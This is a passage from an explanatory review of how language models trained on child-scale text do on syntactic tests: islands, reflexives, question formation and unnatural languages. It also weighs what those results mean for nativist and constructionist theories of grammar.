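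The 68% for islands is an average of very different results. The transformers scored 94% on pairs like "What did the girl see that he likes?" and "What did the girl see whether he likes?", though this may be partly because "that" is much more common than "whether". They scored 74% on clauses like "after seeing Jack". They scored only 37% on relative clauses, usually preferring "What did Ruth who helped like the girl?" to "What did Ruth who helped the girl like?" The word-counting model did even worse on these (26%), so familiar sequences like "like the girl" probably favor the wrong sentence. With 100 million words, the transformers reached 65% on relative clauses.

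The reflexives also divide into an easy and a hard type. After 100 million words, the transformers scored 91% on pairs like the one about the boy and the girl, but 55% on a type that includes sentences like "The man who helped the girl hurt himself". A learner that matched "himself" or "herself" to the nearest noun would show much the same pattern, doing well on the first type and getting some templates of the second right and others wrong.

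The "wanna" pairs don't isolate the contraction rule. Yang and colleagues avoided comparing "wanna" with "want to" because "want to" is much more common. But a model can reject "Who do you wanna laugh?" just because "laugh" doesn't take an object. Scores on these pairs also varied a lot between training runs. GPT-2 probably scored low because "wanna" is rare in written text.

The question pairs may be harder than necessary. In the published examples, the correct question contains an emphatic "did", as in "Will the man who did read the book leave?", which people seldom say. The pairs are still solvable, since GPT-5.4 chose the correct question at least 97% of the time when the researchers asked it which sentence was grammatical.

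### Do the decisive questions help?

Leaving the decisive questions in the training text made almost no difference. The transformers trained on 10 million words scored 55% when the text included those questions and 56% when it didn't. About 3,000 of the 1.4 million sentences in a text of that size were decisive questions, several times as many as Nina or Adam would have heard by the age of three at the rates Legate and Yang found. The networks didn't learn the rule from thousands of these questions, so the long dispute over how often children hear them hardly matters for these networks.

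The kind of text made more difference. Transformers trained on 100 million words of Wikipedia scored 60% on questions, against 52% for the more childlike text. These scores, from Yang and colleagues, contradict their statement that the childlike text was better for questions too. Wikipedia's sentences are about three times as long and have more complicated syntax, which may help with this rule. The kind of text may matter less for general grammar. Bazin and colleagues report that models trained on 4.3 million words of either Wikipedia or conversations with children got the same score on BLiMP.

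### Networks that turn statements into questions

Other researchers have tested the question rule by training networks to turn statements into questions. The training examples fit both the first-auxiliary rule and the main-clause rule. For example, "My walrus does move the dogs that do wait" becomes "Does my walrus move the dogs that do wait?" under either rule. The researchers then tested the networks on statements with a relative clause in the subject, such as "My walrus that does wait does move the dogs", where the two rules give different questions.

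In *Does syntax need to grow on trees?*, McCoy, Frank and Linzen (2020) compared several network designs in this way and also tested a rule about verb tense. Every design choice affected how the networks generalized, but only networks that processed sentences as trees of nested phrases consistently favored the rules that depend on structure. They took this to suggest that a network needs built-in syntactic structure to generalize as people do.

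That conclusion turned out to depend on the networks' training objective. In *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees* (2024), Kabir Ahuja and colleagues trained ordinary transformers from scratch with five objectives. Futrell and Mahowald (2026) point out in *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* that recurrent networks trained on the same data in 2018 had learned a rule based on word order, whereas transformers trained as language models learned the main-clause rule. Ahuja and colleagues explain this with the Bayesian approach of Perfors, Tenenbaum and Regier.

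So a network doesn't need built-in trees to prefer the main-clause rule. But the training sentences came from a small artificial language, where the relevant structures appear constantly. In *How poor is the stimulus?* (2023), Aditya Yedetore and colleagues instead trained transformers and LSTMs on about 9.6 million words from real conversations with children. Bazin and colleagues report that these networks failed to follow the main-clause rule, which fits the POSH-Bench results. Predicting words can lead to the right rule, but no one has yet shown that it does so with the sentences children actually hear.

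### Stricter tests of islands

A model can choose the right sentence in an island pair for reasons that have nothing to do with islands. It may know, for example, that "seeing" needs an object. Researchers therefore also use sets of four sentences that vary the filler and the gap separately. Here is one set, with invented surprisals in bits:

| | No gap: "...the lion devoured a gazelle at sunrise" | Gap: "...the lion devoured at sunrise" |
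|---|---|---|
| No filler: "I know that..." | 8 | 14 |
| Filler: "I know what..." | 12 | 9 |

The score is the effect of the filler without a gap minus its effect with one:

(12 − 8) − (9 − 14) = 4 + 5 = 9 bits

A high score means that the model connects fillers with gaps. Katherine Howitt and colleagues explain in *Generalizations across filler-gap dependencies in neural language models* (2024) that the score should fall to about zero inside an island, because the connection is impossible there.

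Ethan Wilcox and colleagues developed this method in *What do RNN Language Models Learn about Filler-Gap Dependencies?* (2018). The two LSTMs they tested had learned to connect fillers with gaps and respected some islands. Each failed to learn one type of island that the other had learned, and neither learned subject islands. In 2024 Wilcox, Richard Futrell and Roger Levy extended the positive results to transformers and more types of island. These results and GPT-2's 95% on POSH-Bench are strong evidence against the 2015 claim that statistical learners can't make such distinctions. But these models were trained on far more language than a child hears.

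Chang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, applied stricter tests to models trained on BabyLM text. One test required a filler to raise surprisal where there was no gap and lower it where there was one, because one effect alone can produce a high overall score. By the main licensing score, a model trained on 10 million words had not learned to connect fillers with gaps in any construction, although it showed one of the two effects in some. A model trained on 100 million words had learned the connection in some constructions and showed sensitivity to "whether" islands, but its score for clauses like "after seeing Jack" didn't fall as it should. Even the original GPT-2 failed parts of the tests.

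These results look worse than those from POSH-Bench, partly because the test is harder and partly because it has only 20 items per construction and so could miss a small effect. Chang and colleagues also added 100 sentences with adjunct clauses, such as ones beginning with "after", to the training text. The models improved only slightly, which the researchers take as support for innate biases in people. But the smaller text already had 4,145 such clauses and the larger one 20,115, so adding 100 more was unlikely to change much.

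Exceptions to islands are harder still. "Which letter did she burn without reading?" is acceptable even though "without reading" is an island with a gap in it. This gap, which linguists call a parasitic gap, is acceptable because there is another one after "burn". Nur Lan, Emmanuel Chemla and Roni Katzir tested models on such sentences in 2024. According to Bazin and colleagues, models trained on about 10 million words of conversations with children scored barely above chance. Extra examples in the training text improved performance, which suggests that these networks can learn the pattern but that ordinary speech gives them too little evidence for it. This is one of the better cases for the poverty of the stimulus argument, at least for this kind of learner.

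### One rule or many separate patterns?

Fillers and gaps occur in questions, relative clauses and sentences like "The author, the teacher liked", where the object comes first for emphasis. Generative linguists usually treat these constructions as products of one operation. In the usage-based account, children may learn them separately and connect them later.

In *What Exactly do Children Receive in Language Acquisition?*, Zhou, Dai and colleagues (2026) counted such sentences in recordings from 57 collections. Ordinary questions were about ten times as common as relative clauses or questions inside other sentences, such as "I wonder who she saw". The researchers then used filtered training on about two million tokens of adult speech to children. Removing one of these three constructions made the models worse mainly at that construction, so the models seem to learn each one largely from its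 own examples. Howitt and colleagues likewise found that extra examples of one construction didn't help LSTMs with others.

Desai and Nair (2026), in *Filling in the Mechanisms*, looked for a shared mechanism inside a BabyLM model. They found a direction in its internal vectors that distinguishes sentences with a filler from those without one. They then copied the value along that direction from a sentence with a filler into one without, and measured how far the model's prediction shifted toward a gap. On their scale, an effect of 3 to 6 is moderate and one above 8 is strong. The effect was about 3 after 10 million tokens and passed 8 after about 50 million. By 100 million tokens, copying between two questions had an effect of 10.6, compared with 6 to 8 for copying between a question and a sentence like "The author, the teacher liked", depending on which of the two the value came from.

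The model had therefore learned something the two constructions share and something specific to each. Sasha Boguraev, Christopher Potts and Kyle Mahowald found more widespread sharing in a much larger model in *Causal Interventions Reveal Shared Structure Across English Filler–Gap Constructions* (2025). This progression from separate patterns to a more general one resembles the usage-based account of children. Children, though, already respond to fillers and gaps at 18 months, long before they have heard 50 million words. Desai and Nair conclude that models of acquisition need biases specific to language. But the network's delay shows only that it lacks something children have, which could just as well be a general ability.

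### Adding a bias to the network

If ordinary transformers learn too slowly, researchers can give them a head start. Yang and colleagues tried three ways to do this, each with 10 million words of text.

The first trained the network on strings of brackets before any English. Each opening bracket has a matching closing bracket later in the string, so the network gets practice with long-distance connections without learning any words. The second used a parser to work out which words in each training sentence depend on which others. Training then pushed the network to give more attention to words that are close together in that structure, even if they are far apart in the sentence.

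The third imitated a young child's limited memory. The psychologist Elissa Newport proposed in 1990 that this limit helps children, because they start with small pieces of language and aren't distracted by the rest. In the network, each earlier word gets an attention score, and the researchers subtracted a penalty from it:

penalty = distance in words × 0.6ᵗ

Here t is the number of passes through the text. For a word ten places back, the penalty is 6 when t = 1 and 0.06 when t = 10, so the network can use longer stretches of text as training continues.

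The tree structure raised scores the most on BLiMP and two other general tests, followed by limited memory. The gains on POSH-Bench were smaller and less consistent. Trees helped with reflexives and questions but not with islands, and brackets combined with limited memory helped with islands.

Yang and colleagues suggest that learners may need several biases at once, or that other ways of building in the same biases would work better. Another possible reason is that general tests contain many common patterns. A bias that speeds up learning will quickly raise scores on these tests, but it won't necessarily favor the right rule when nearly all the training sentences also fit a wrong one. The results for trees are also hard to relate to children, because the network received a parse of every training sentence. A child with an innate readiness for nested phrases would still have to work out each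 sentence's structure herself.

### The models' progress and the children's

Yang and colleagues set their results beside older experiments with children. The scores for models in this table are for transformers trained without direct evidence:

| | Younger children | Older children | Models, 10 million words | Models, 50 million words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Islands like "after seeing Jack" | 67% (age 3) | 78% (age 4) | 74% | 91% |
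| Islands in relative clauses | 55% (age 3–4) | 93% (age 4–5) | 37% | 42% |
| Questions | 38% (about 3–4½) | 80% (about 4½–6) | 56% | 54% |
| Reflexives | 58% (age 4–4½) | 89% (age 6–6½) | 53% | 65% |

Children improve quickly on all four, while the models improve clearly on two and hardly at all on the others. The percentages themselves aren't comparable, because the children had to produce sentences or act them out, whereas the models chose between two sentences and could get half right by guessing.

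For questions, the table understates the gap between the models and children. The children's figures come from Crain and Nakayama's experiment, where none of the wrong answers was the first-auxiliary error, which is the error POSH-Bench tests. The models are close to guessing on this test, whereas even the three-year-olds in the experiment showed a clear preference.

### Which nativist claim survives

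The evidence now counts against the strongest nativist claim, that a learner without innate grammar could get nowhere with these rules from a child's input. Transformers trained on 10 million words learn to avoid some island violations, and with more text they usually choose the right reflexive in simple cases. Some of this success may come from shortcuts, but children could use the same shortcuts as a first step. The nativist argument also can't rest only on the rarity of direct evidence, since removing that evidence made so little difference.

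The results are still consistent with the more modest claim that children bring some bias to language that these networks lack. No network in these studies learned the question rule from a child's amount of ordinary speech, and parasitic gaps and islands in relative clauses were nearly as difficult. Bazin and colleagues similarly conclude that current models neither refute the poverty of the stimulus argument nor prove that universal grammar is necessary.

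These results don't show that the missing bias is specific to language. The networks also lacked sound, sight and anyone to talk to, though sight can't be essential, since blind children learn language too. Most were small versions of GPT-2, a design from 2019. Futrell and Mahowald warn against treating the limits of research in 2026 as permanent. A single network that learned the question rule from 50 million words of ordinary speech would undercut the strongest remaining case.

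## Does it matter that language models can learn unnatural languages?

Some nativists would be unimpressed even by a network that learned the question rule from as much speech as a child hears. They want a theory of language to explain why many imaginable languages don't exist, and a learner that can acquire any language doesn't explain this. Futrell and Mahowald disagree with this objection and compare it to a familiar complaint about epicycles, the circles upon circles that Ptolemy used to predict how planets move around the Earth. With enough epicycles, an astronomer can fit any path, so a good fit doesn't show how planets really move.

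Chomsky, Ian Roberts and Jeffrey Watumull wrote in a 2023 newspaper essay that programs like ChatGPT learn "humanly possible and humanly impossible languages with equal facility". In *Large language models are not about natural language* (2025), Bolhuis, Moro and colleagues call the models "useless for linguistics", partly for this reason. They say children can't acquire patterns based on the linear order of words, though networks detect such patterns easily.

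### What makes a language impossible

According to *No Such Thing as a General Learner* (2024), the linguist Andrea Moro defines an impossible language as one whose rules depend on fixed positions in the string of words. An example is a language that puts a verb's singular or plural marker exactly four words after the verb, whatever those words are.

Other unnatural languages are unlikely but not impossible. Xu, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2025) point out in *Can Language Models Learn Typologically Implausible Languages?* that no known language has rules that count past two, while other patterns across languages are only strong tendencies. For example, languages that put the verb before the object usually have prepositions ("in the house"), but not always.

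It is hard to tell which unattested languages are impossible, because migration and contact between peoples also affect which languages exist, so a pattern may be missing by accident. Ziv, Lan and Chemla (2025), in *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally*, reserve "impossible" for languages that violate innate biases specific to language. This definition is clear, but applying it requires first deciding what those biases are, and the two sides disagree about that.

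### Altered versions of English

In *Mission*, Kallini, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2024) tested the claim about models by altering the BabyLM training text. The table shows what some of their rules do to "He cleans his very messy bookshelf". In the paper, the rules apply to tokens, except the last, which counts words.

| Alteration | Result |
|---|---|
| A new random order for every sentence | messy his very bookshelf He cleans |
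| One scrambled order for all sentences of the same length | bookshelf very He his messy cleans |
| The same reordering within each group of three | his He cleans bookshelf very messy |
| Every second word first, then the rest | He his messy cleans very bookshelf |
| Reversal after a randomly placed marker R | He cleans his R bookshelf messy very |
| Complete reversal, with the marker | bookshelf messy very R his cleans He |
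| A singular marker S four words after the verb | He clean his very messy bookshelf S |

Each altered text had a control. For the reversals it was English with the marker R added, and for the last rule it was English with S directly after the verb ("He clean S his very messy bookshelf"). The researchers trained small GPT-2 models from scratch on each text, five per language, and measured their perplexity on new sentences from the same language:

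perplexity = 2^(average surprisal per token)

A perplexity of 20 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it had to choose among 20 equally likely tokens.

Every altered language was harder to learn than its control. Random order was the hardest, followed by the orders that depended on sentence length and then the scrambled groups. Smaller scrambled groups were easier than larger ones. The reversed languages were much closer to English in difficulty, and the counting rules made very little difference to perplexity.

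Since the marker is only a small part of each sentence, Kallini and colleagues also measured its surprisal. The control models predicted the marker better than the models that had to count, and showed higher surprisal when it was missing. The models that had to count still learned to predict it in the right place. Internally, they also represented whether the subject was singular or plural in much the same way as the control models, though they took longer to learn this.

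All these alterations except random order are reversible, so anyone who knew the rule could restore the original. A perfect learner would therefore reach the same total surprisal on the altered text as on the control, and any gap reflects the learner's inductive bias. For random order, part of the gap is unavoidable. Six different words have 720 possible orders, so the order alone contributes log₂ 720, or about 9.5 bits, to the surprisal of a six-word sentence, however good the learner is.

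Kallini and colleagues think the bias favors information locality, the tendency for words that help predict each other to be close together. This fits their results well, because scrambling separates "messy" from "bookshelf", while complete reversal keeps them side by side.

The counting test has a flaw, which Hunter (2024), in *Kallini et al. (2024) do not compare impossible languages with constituency-based ones*, explains. In the control language the marker is next to the verb, and in the altered language it is four words away. The altered language may be harder because of the distance and not because of the counting. Hunter suggests a control in which the marker is also away from the verb, but comes at the end of the object:

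| | Marker four words after the verb | Marker after the object |
|---|---|---|
| Long object | He clean his very messy bookshelf S | He clean his very messy bookshelf S |
| Short object | He clean it with a big S red broom | He clean it S with a big red broom |

Human languages have many rules like the one on the right and none like the one on the left. If models learned both equally easily, they would lack the preference that nativists care about most.

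### More languages and larger models

Later studies looked beyond English for a boundary between natural and unnatural languages. *Anything Goes?* (Yang, Aoyama and colleagues, 2025) used translations of the same sentences into 12 languages, with about 10 million words in the English version. GPT-2 models learned each language better than its scrambled and reversed versions, except that Italian with every two tokens swapped was about as easy to learn as ordinary Italian. In French, Italian and Portuguese, some of these differences in learning shrank or became unreliable as training went on.

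When the researchers compared all the languages together, perplexity no longer separated the natural languages from the unnatural ones. Russian, Turkish and Arabic had higher perplexity than English with its tokens scrambled in groups of three. Evelina Leivada and colleagues cite such inconsistencies in *Large Language Model probabilities cannot reliably distinguish between possible and impossible language* (2025). But perplexity is hard to compare across languages, because real languages also differ in how predictable their tokens are.

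Yang and colleagues then trained models on word orders that no known language uses, as in "She enjoyed books three the fantastically interesting a lot". Measured by perplexity, these orders were no harder to learn than the originals, and in English they were easier. One likely reason is that the altered texts always used the same order, while real languages allow exceptions such as "a beautiful five days". In a second test, models trained on the original languages preferred their own order to the alternative more consistently than models trained on the unattested orders did, so whether the unattested orders are harder to learn depends on the measure.

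Xu and colleagues tested languages that were unlikely but not impossible. They changed one feature of English or Japanese at a time, for example by turning "in the house" into "the house in". Models often learned these languages more slowly but eventually did equally well by some measures. The altered texts also contained errors, including in about a fifth of the English preposition swaps. The researchers accept that these errors could explain part or all of the difference.

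The most negative results come from Ziv and colleagues. They applied six alterations to nine languages and found that GPT-2 learned the natural version more easily in only 28 of 54 comparisons, about what chance would produce. They divided text into tokens differently and used different training settings, which may explain why their results differ from the earlier ones. They argue that a real preference for natural languages shouldn't depend on such details.

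The results behind the total of 28 varied by type of alteration, though. Models preferred the natural version in eight of nine languages when the alteration swapped neighboring tokens, but in only two of nine when it reversed the whole sentence. Reversal is a poor test anyway, because it keeps phrases together. Japanese puts verbs after their objects and uses postpositions, so parts of reversed English are quite natural.

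The results conflict even for reversed text. *Large Language Models and Impossible Language Acquisition* (2026) reports that a small GPT-2 learned English much better than reversed English, but this is based on only one training run for each.

Larger models make the gaps smaller. Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Makes It Possible*, trained models of several sizes on similar altered texts. The table shows how much higher each model's perplexity was than on the matching control:

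| Alteration | GPT-2 | Llama 3.2, 3 billion parameters | Qwen2.5, 14 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 84% | 92% | 39% |
| Order fixed by sentence length | 58% | 37% | 17% |
| Reversal after a marker | 10% | 7% | 3% |
| Marker four words after the verb | 33% | 13% | 1% |

Within the Llama and Qwen families, the gap for random order grew slightly with model size, as expected if there is no rule to learn. The other gaps mostly shrank. Jia and colleagues conclude that their results are closer to Chomsky's view than results from small models are.

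But Llama and Qwen had already learned from enormous amounts of ordinary text, so they only had to learn how the altered language differed from one they had already learned. That is much easier than learning it from scratch. The experiment shows that large models are flexible, but it doesn't show what they would learn easily as a first language.

### The exchange in *Behavioral and Brain Sciences*

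In *Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language*, Bowers and Mitchell (2025) argue that Kallini and colleagues found only two kinds of impossible language that were clearly hard for language models to learn. One was random, so there was nothing to learn. The other had a different scrambled order for each sentence length, which amounts to many languages at once. Bowers and Mitchell say that any learner would struggle with these two, and that models learned several other impossible languages almost as easily as English.

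They also cite a theorem that a learning method that does well on some kinds of data must do badly on others. They therefore expect some languages to be hard for models, and think the important fact is that models easily learn languages that people can't. But the theorem doesn't predict which languages will be hard, so the finding that models learn English better than scrambled English is still informative.

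Futrell and Mahowald reply that every altered language in the 2024 study was harder than English. This is correct, but the gaps for reversal and counting were small, so it doesn't answer the point about size. Their more important reply is that a model can be informative without sharing every human bias. Information locality, for instance, could help both people and networks learn language even if networks can also learn things people can't.

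In *Language models as tools for investigating the distinction between possible and impossible*, Kallini and Potts (2025) propose using the failures to improve the models. Researchers would train models on matched pairs of possible and impossible languages, work out which biases explain the results, and change the design to make the models more like people. One idea is to limit the models' nearly perfect memory for earlier words, which might strengthen their preference for locality.

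*Language Acquisition Device in Large Language Models* (2026) describes training models on artificial sequences with nested structure and displacement before training them on ordinary text, to make them more resistant to unnatural languages. If this works, it will show which bias is enough to produce that resistance, but not whether children have the same bias.

### What people do when taught such rules

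Both the objection and many of the replies assume that people can't learn impossible languages, but there is little direct evidence for this. No one could ethically raise a child on an invented language with impossible rules. In one of the earliest experiments, researchers taught a single man, a gifted language learner called Christopher, both Berber and Epun, an invented language that broke supposed universals. As *Language Re-generation* (2026) points out, most theoretical claims about impossible languages lack systematic tests.

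The best-known experiment is by Musso, Moro and colleagues (2003), in *Broca's Area and the Language Instinct*. German speakers learned real rules of Italian or Japanese, and "unreal" rules that used the same words but broke principles of universal grammar. Some of the unreal rules required counting words, for example to place a negative. Brain scans showed that activity in Broca's area, a region involved in grammar, increased as people learned the real rules but not the unreal ones.

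Bolhuis and colleagues cite this and a similar experiment as evidence that the brain distinguishes possible from impossible languages. They describe the effect as inhibition of a network that includes Broca's area in response to impossible languages. But the 2003 paper's summary reports only that the increase was specific to real rules.

Futrell and Mahowald point instead to the participants' behavior. People learned the impossible version of Italian about as accurately and quickly as the real one. Their success is a problem for the argument that a model's success with such rules disqualifies it as a model of human learning.

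Nativists can reasonably answer, as Hunter notes, that people may learn a simple counting rule in a laboratory by using other mental abilities, much as they would solve a puzzle. The scans fit this explanation. But the participants were adults who had used German all their lives, so their brains may have responded differently to rules that resembled the ones they knew. The experiment can't show that the difference is innate, and learning a few rules is also very different from acquiring a whole language.

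### How universals could arise without a ban

The objection also assumes that the nature of the learner has to explain which languages exist. On the usage-based account, learning is only part of the explanation, because languages also change as people use them and pass them on. A child might be able to learn a language that no community would ever develop or keep.

One influence on the structure of human languages is processing. People understand sentences word by word with limited memory, so sentences are easier to understand when related words are close together. A language whose word order depended on sentence length would be especially awkward, because speakers would have to know how many words they were going to say before choosing the first.

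The demands of communication may also explain some of the patterns that human languages share. Kallini and colleagues cite work by Michael Hahn, Dan Jurafsky and Richard Futrell, who found in 2020 that several word-order universals can result from a compromise between keeping a language simple and keeping it unambiguous.

Language change can then turn a small preference into a large difference. Suppose that half of all languages have an awkward word order. In each generation, 2% of them lose it, and 0.02% of the other languages adopt it. The share p of languages with the awkward order changes like this:

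next p = p − 0.02p + 0.0002(1 − p)

After 200 generations, the share has fallen from 50% to about 2%, and it eventually settles at about 1%. Every child in this invented example can learn the awkward order, and most who hear it learn it.

There is some evidence that people have such preferences. Xu and colleagues cite experiments by Jennifer Culbertson and others in which adults and children learning invented languages favored consistent orders, such as putting both adjectives and numbers on the same side of the noun. Even speakers of languages with mixed orders did this. Xu and colleagues' own results, if they aren't due to noise, suggest that a learner without biases specific to language can have similar preferences.

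This explanation works better for tendencies than for absolute universals. A weak preference makes a word order rare, but no known language has a rule like "four words after the verb". Hunter stresses that, on the nativist view, such rules never arise, rather than dying out over time, because no child's linguistic development would produce them.

Constructionists can also explain why such rules would not arise. If grammar grows out of phrases that people use for a purpose, a marker should first appear next to the words it relates to. A marker four words after the verb would follow "bookshelf" in one sentence and "big" in another, so it would have no stable connection to the meaning or the neighboring words. This argument about how grammar should develop is plausible, but it has much less experimental support than the preference for consistent word order.

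## How should a language model's grammar be tested and interpreted?

If grammar grows out of phrases that people use, speakers should know many facts about particular words. Goldberg gives the example of "hazard a guess". In a billion-word collection of American English, "a guess" follows the verb "hazard" about half the time. When 20 people completed the sentence "I can't try to hazard...", about half of them supplied "a guess". But people also vary the phrase, writing "hazard a wild guess" and "hazard guesses".

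Many tests of language models check whether a model applies a rule to every word in a category, however rare the word. By that standard, a model that does well with some verbs and badly with others hasn't learned the rule. But if grammar is a network of partly productive constructions, a good model should show some of this unevenness, because people also use constructions more readily with some verbs than with others.

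### The case against rules, and for them

Weissweiler, Mahowald and Goldberg (2025), in *Linguistic Generalizations are not Rules*, argue that researchers have relied too heavily on rule-based tests. They point out that the slots of a construction are restricted in ways that categories like "noun" don't capture. For example, "Semiconductor chips are the new oil" fits the pattern "X is the new Y", but "Orange is the new oil" makes little sense. A construction can also change how people interpret the words in its slots, so that "three rest stops ago" refers to a time.

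Weissweiler and her co-authors criticize a 2020 test by Najoung Kim and Tal Linzen, in which models did poorly at generalizing from sentences like "Jane gave the cake to John" to ones like "Jane gave John the cake". They argue that speakers' choice between these patterns depends on the verb, the dialect and what the conversation has already mentioned. Anyone who generalized freely would also wrongly say "Explain him the problem". This is a good reason not to expect the same behavior with every verb, but models should still succeed with "give", which English speakers use in both patterns.

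The opposing case goes back to the philosophers Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn, who argued in 1988 that a word must contribute roughly the same meaning wherever it occurs. Anyone who understands "John loves the girl" also understands "The girl loves John", and they thought a theory of the mind should explain why. In 2018 Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni similarly noted that a person who learns a new verb, "dax", immediately understands "dax twice". On this view, grammar consists of systematic generalization, because this lets people understand sentences that nobody has said before. In a 2024 survey of 79 researchers in language technology, 87% thought language models were not good enough at building the meaning of a whole from its parts, and 39% thought doing so requires explicit symbolic rules.

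Weissweiler and colleagues answer with examples in which meaning depends on the particular words. To "think twice" is to hesitate, and mosquitoes love a girl in a different way than a cat does. But in both cases the subject of "love" is the one that does the loving. Similarly, an English speaker who hears about "the blurks" knows to use "are" rather than "is" without knowing what a blurk is. Weissweiler and colleagues accept that some constructions may behave like rules, as a limiting case, so the two sides disagree partly about how much of language is close to that limit.

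Their argument also risks excusing almost any failure. In 2023 Lukas Berglund and colleagues reported that models that had learned "A is B" often couldn't infer "B is A". Weissweiler and her co-authors point out that ordinary sentences are rarely reversible. For example, the comparison "A mental illness is the same as a physical illness" makes a different point when reversed. But a statement that identifies one person as another can be reversed without this problem, and they concede that it may be reasonable to expect models to reverse symmetric facts. A model's sensitivity to particular words counts in its favor only if people are sensitive to the same words in a similar way.

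### Sorting sentences by verb or by construction

Since a model's answers alone may not show how it reached them, researchers also examine the vectors it computes. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2022), in *Neural reality of argument structure constructions*, adapted an experiment that Giulia Bencini and Goldberg published in 2000. Participants sorted 16 sentences into four piles by overall meaning. The sentences combined four verbs with four constructions, as in these examples:

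| | Double object | Caused motion |
|---|---|---|
| throw | Chris threw Linda the pencil | Pat threw the keys onto the roof |
| slice | Jennifer sliced Terry an apple | Meg sliced the ham onto the plate |

A person could sort the sentences by verb, putting the two "throw" sentences together, or by construction, putting together the two in which someone receives something. On average, people's piles were closer to a sort by construction.

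Li and colleagues tested the models by averaging the vectors of all the words in a sentence and grouping the sentences with the most similar averages. They counted how many sentences would have to change groups to produce a perfect sort by verb or by construction. A model trained on 1 million tokens grouped sentences more by verb. Models trained on 10 million or more grouped them more by construction, and this preference grew with the amount of training text. Chinese learners of English show a similar shift from beginner to advanced levels.

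The parallel is interesting but not very secure. Sentences with the same construction contain the same kinds of words in the same order, so form alone could make their vectors similar. The human results also vary. Bencini and Goldberg got significantly different results from two groups whose instructions differed only in wording. In a later German experiment, people sorted mainly by verb, whereas models given the same sentences sorted by construction.

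In their other experiment, Li and colleagues used nonsense sentences made of random real words, such as "She traded her the epicenter". They measured how close the vector for a verb such as "traded" was to the average vectors of four verbs ("gave", "made", "put" and "took") whose meanings match four constructions. For every construction, the matching verb was closest. But "gave" usually occurs in the double object construction, so its vector may reflect that form as well as the idea of transfer. Li and colleagues acknowledge this problem and suggest asking whether the sentence implies that someone received something.

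### The distance between two constructions

On a constructionist view, some sentences are better examples of a construction than others. In *Meaning-infused grammar* (2025), Rakshit and Goldberg tested whether a model's vectors reflect these differences, using 5,000 pairs of sentences like "Ava gave him a book" and "Ava gave a book to him", with 200 verbs. The pairs came from Robert Hawkins and colleagues' *Investigating representations of verb bias in neural language models* (2020), in which 1,011 people moved a slider to show which version they preferred and how strongly.

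Rakshit and Goldberg divided the sentences into five groups by strength of preference. "Maria asked him some questions" is in the group with the strongest preferences, while "Michael took the woman the blanket" is in the group with the weakest. They then computed a vector for each sentence at all 24 layers of Pythia-1.4B, and measured how far apart the two constructions were in each group. One of their measures was energy distance:

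energy distance² = 2 × (average distance between sentences of different constructions) − (average distance between double object sentences) − (average distance between sentences with "to")

Suppose sentences of the same construction are 0.9 apart on average. If sentences of different constructions are 1.2 apart on average, the result is 2.4 − 1.8 = 0.6, and if they are 1.0 apart, it is 0.2. If the two sets of vectors have the same distribution, the result is zero.

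At nearly every layer, the constructions were further apart in groups with stronger preferences. The groups ranked in the same order on a different measure and in other Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Rakshit and Goldberg conclude that the models have learned graded representations "infused" with meaning.

Vocabulary may explain part of this result. As they describe the groups, the one with the strongest preferences contains double object sentences that suit the double object construction and "to" sentences that suit the "to" construction. These two sets therefore tend to contain different verbs and nouns, while sentences without a strong preference can contain much the same words in both constructions. Constructionists could answer that typical words are part of what makes a construction distinct, but researchers could still check how much vocabulary contributes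 by comparing only the double object and "to" versions of the same sentences.

### Moving information between constructions

A difference between vectors may also have no effect on what a model predicts. To find out, researchers can intervene, as Desai and Nair did when they copied a value from a sentence with a filler into one without. *Causal Interventions Reveal Shared Structure Across English Filler–Gap Constructions* gives the calculation:

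new vector = b + (s·a − b·a) a

Here b is a vector from a sentence without a filler, such as "I know that the man liked", and s is the corresponding vector from "I know who the man liked". The direction a is learned from examples. If s has the value 3 along this direction and b has −1, the researchers add 4 to b along it and leave the rest of b unchanged. The model should normally expect an object such as "him" after "I know that the man liked". If the direction carries information about the filler, the model should expect the sentence to end after this change.

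Boguraev, Potts and Mahowald then applied a direction learned from one construction to others, such as "It was the boy that the man liked". They tested seven constructions, including questions and relative clauses, on three Pythia models. The effect transferred to other constructions far more than to two control patterns, one of which was subject-verb agreement. This is better evidence of a shared mechanism than similar vectors would be, because changing the vectors changed the models' predictions in the expected way.

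But the sharing was uneven. The effect was weaker when the direction came from sentences about people ("who") and the test sentences were about things ("what"), even within one construction. This difference plays no role in standard accounts of fillers and gaps. Directions from common constructions also tended to have more effect in other constructions, and rare constructions tended to be more affected by directions from elsewhere. That trend is tentative, since there were only seven constructions, and directions from relative clauses, one of the most common, had little effect elsewhere. Directions learned from one-clause sentences worked poorly in some parts of two-clause sentences.

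A single rule that ignored individual words should produce equally strong effects everywhere, and a list of unrelated patterns should produce none. The results fall in between, as they should if constructions form a network, but a general rule that the models have learned imperfectly could also explain them. Boguraev and colleagues leave both interpretations open and note that the question of how systematic a rule has to be also arises for people.

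### "Pepulativity" or "pepulativeness"?

A learner that follows a rule and one that copies similar examples make the same predictions for very regular patterns. *Derivational morphology reveals analogical generalization in large language models* (Hofmann, Weissweiler and colleagues, 2025) therefore examines a less regular pattern, the choice between the English endings "-ity" and "-ness". Adjectives in "-able" usually take "-ity" ("availability") and those in "-ish" take "-ness" ("selfishness"), but those in "-ive" and "-ous" vary.

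The researchers trained two simple learners on words from the text that GPT-J, an open language model, had learned from. One learner finds rules and applies the most reliable one that fits a new word. The other stores examples and chooses the ending that has the most support among similar words. All three then chose endings for 200 invented adjectives that did not occur in the training text. The table shows how often the best version of each learner made the same choice as GPT-J:

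| Adjectives ending in | Invented example | Rules | Analogy |
|---|---|---|---|
| -able | tegornable | 89.3% | 89.3% |
| -ish | friquish | 99.7% | 99.7% |
| -ive | cormasive | 66.2% | 68.8% |
| -ous | momogorous | 65.7% | 70.3% |

For "pepulative", the most reliable rule is to add "-ity" after "-tive", which gives "pepulativity". But "pepulative" is very similar to "manipulative", and "manipulativeness" occurs 1,544 times in the training text, compared with 26 for "manipulativity". The version of the analogy learner that counts every occurrence chooses "pepulativeness", and so does GPT-J.

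Hofmann and colleagues also looked at real words that occur with only one of the two endings. They argue that if GPT-J formed regular words like "selfishness" by rule, it would not have to store them, so a word's frequency shouldn't matter. Yet GPT-J favored the correct ending more strongly for common words than for rare ones, even among the most regular adjectives.

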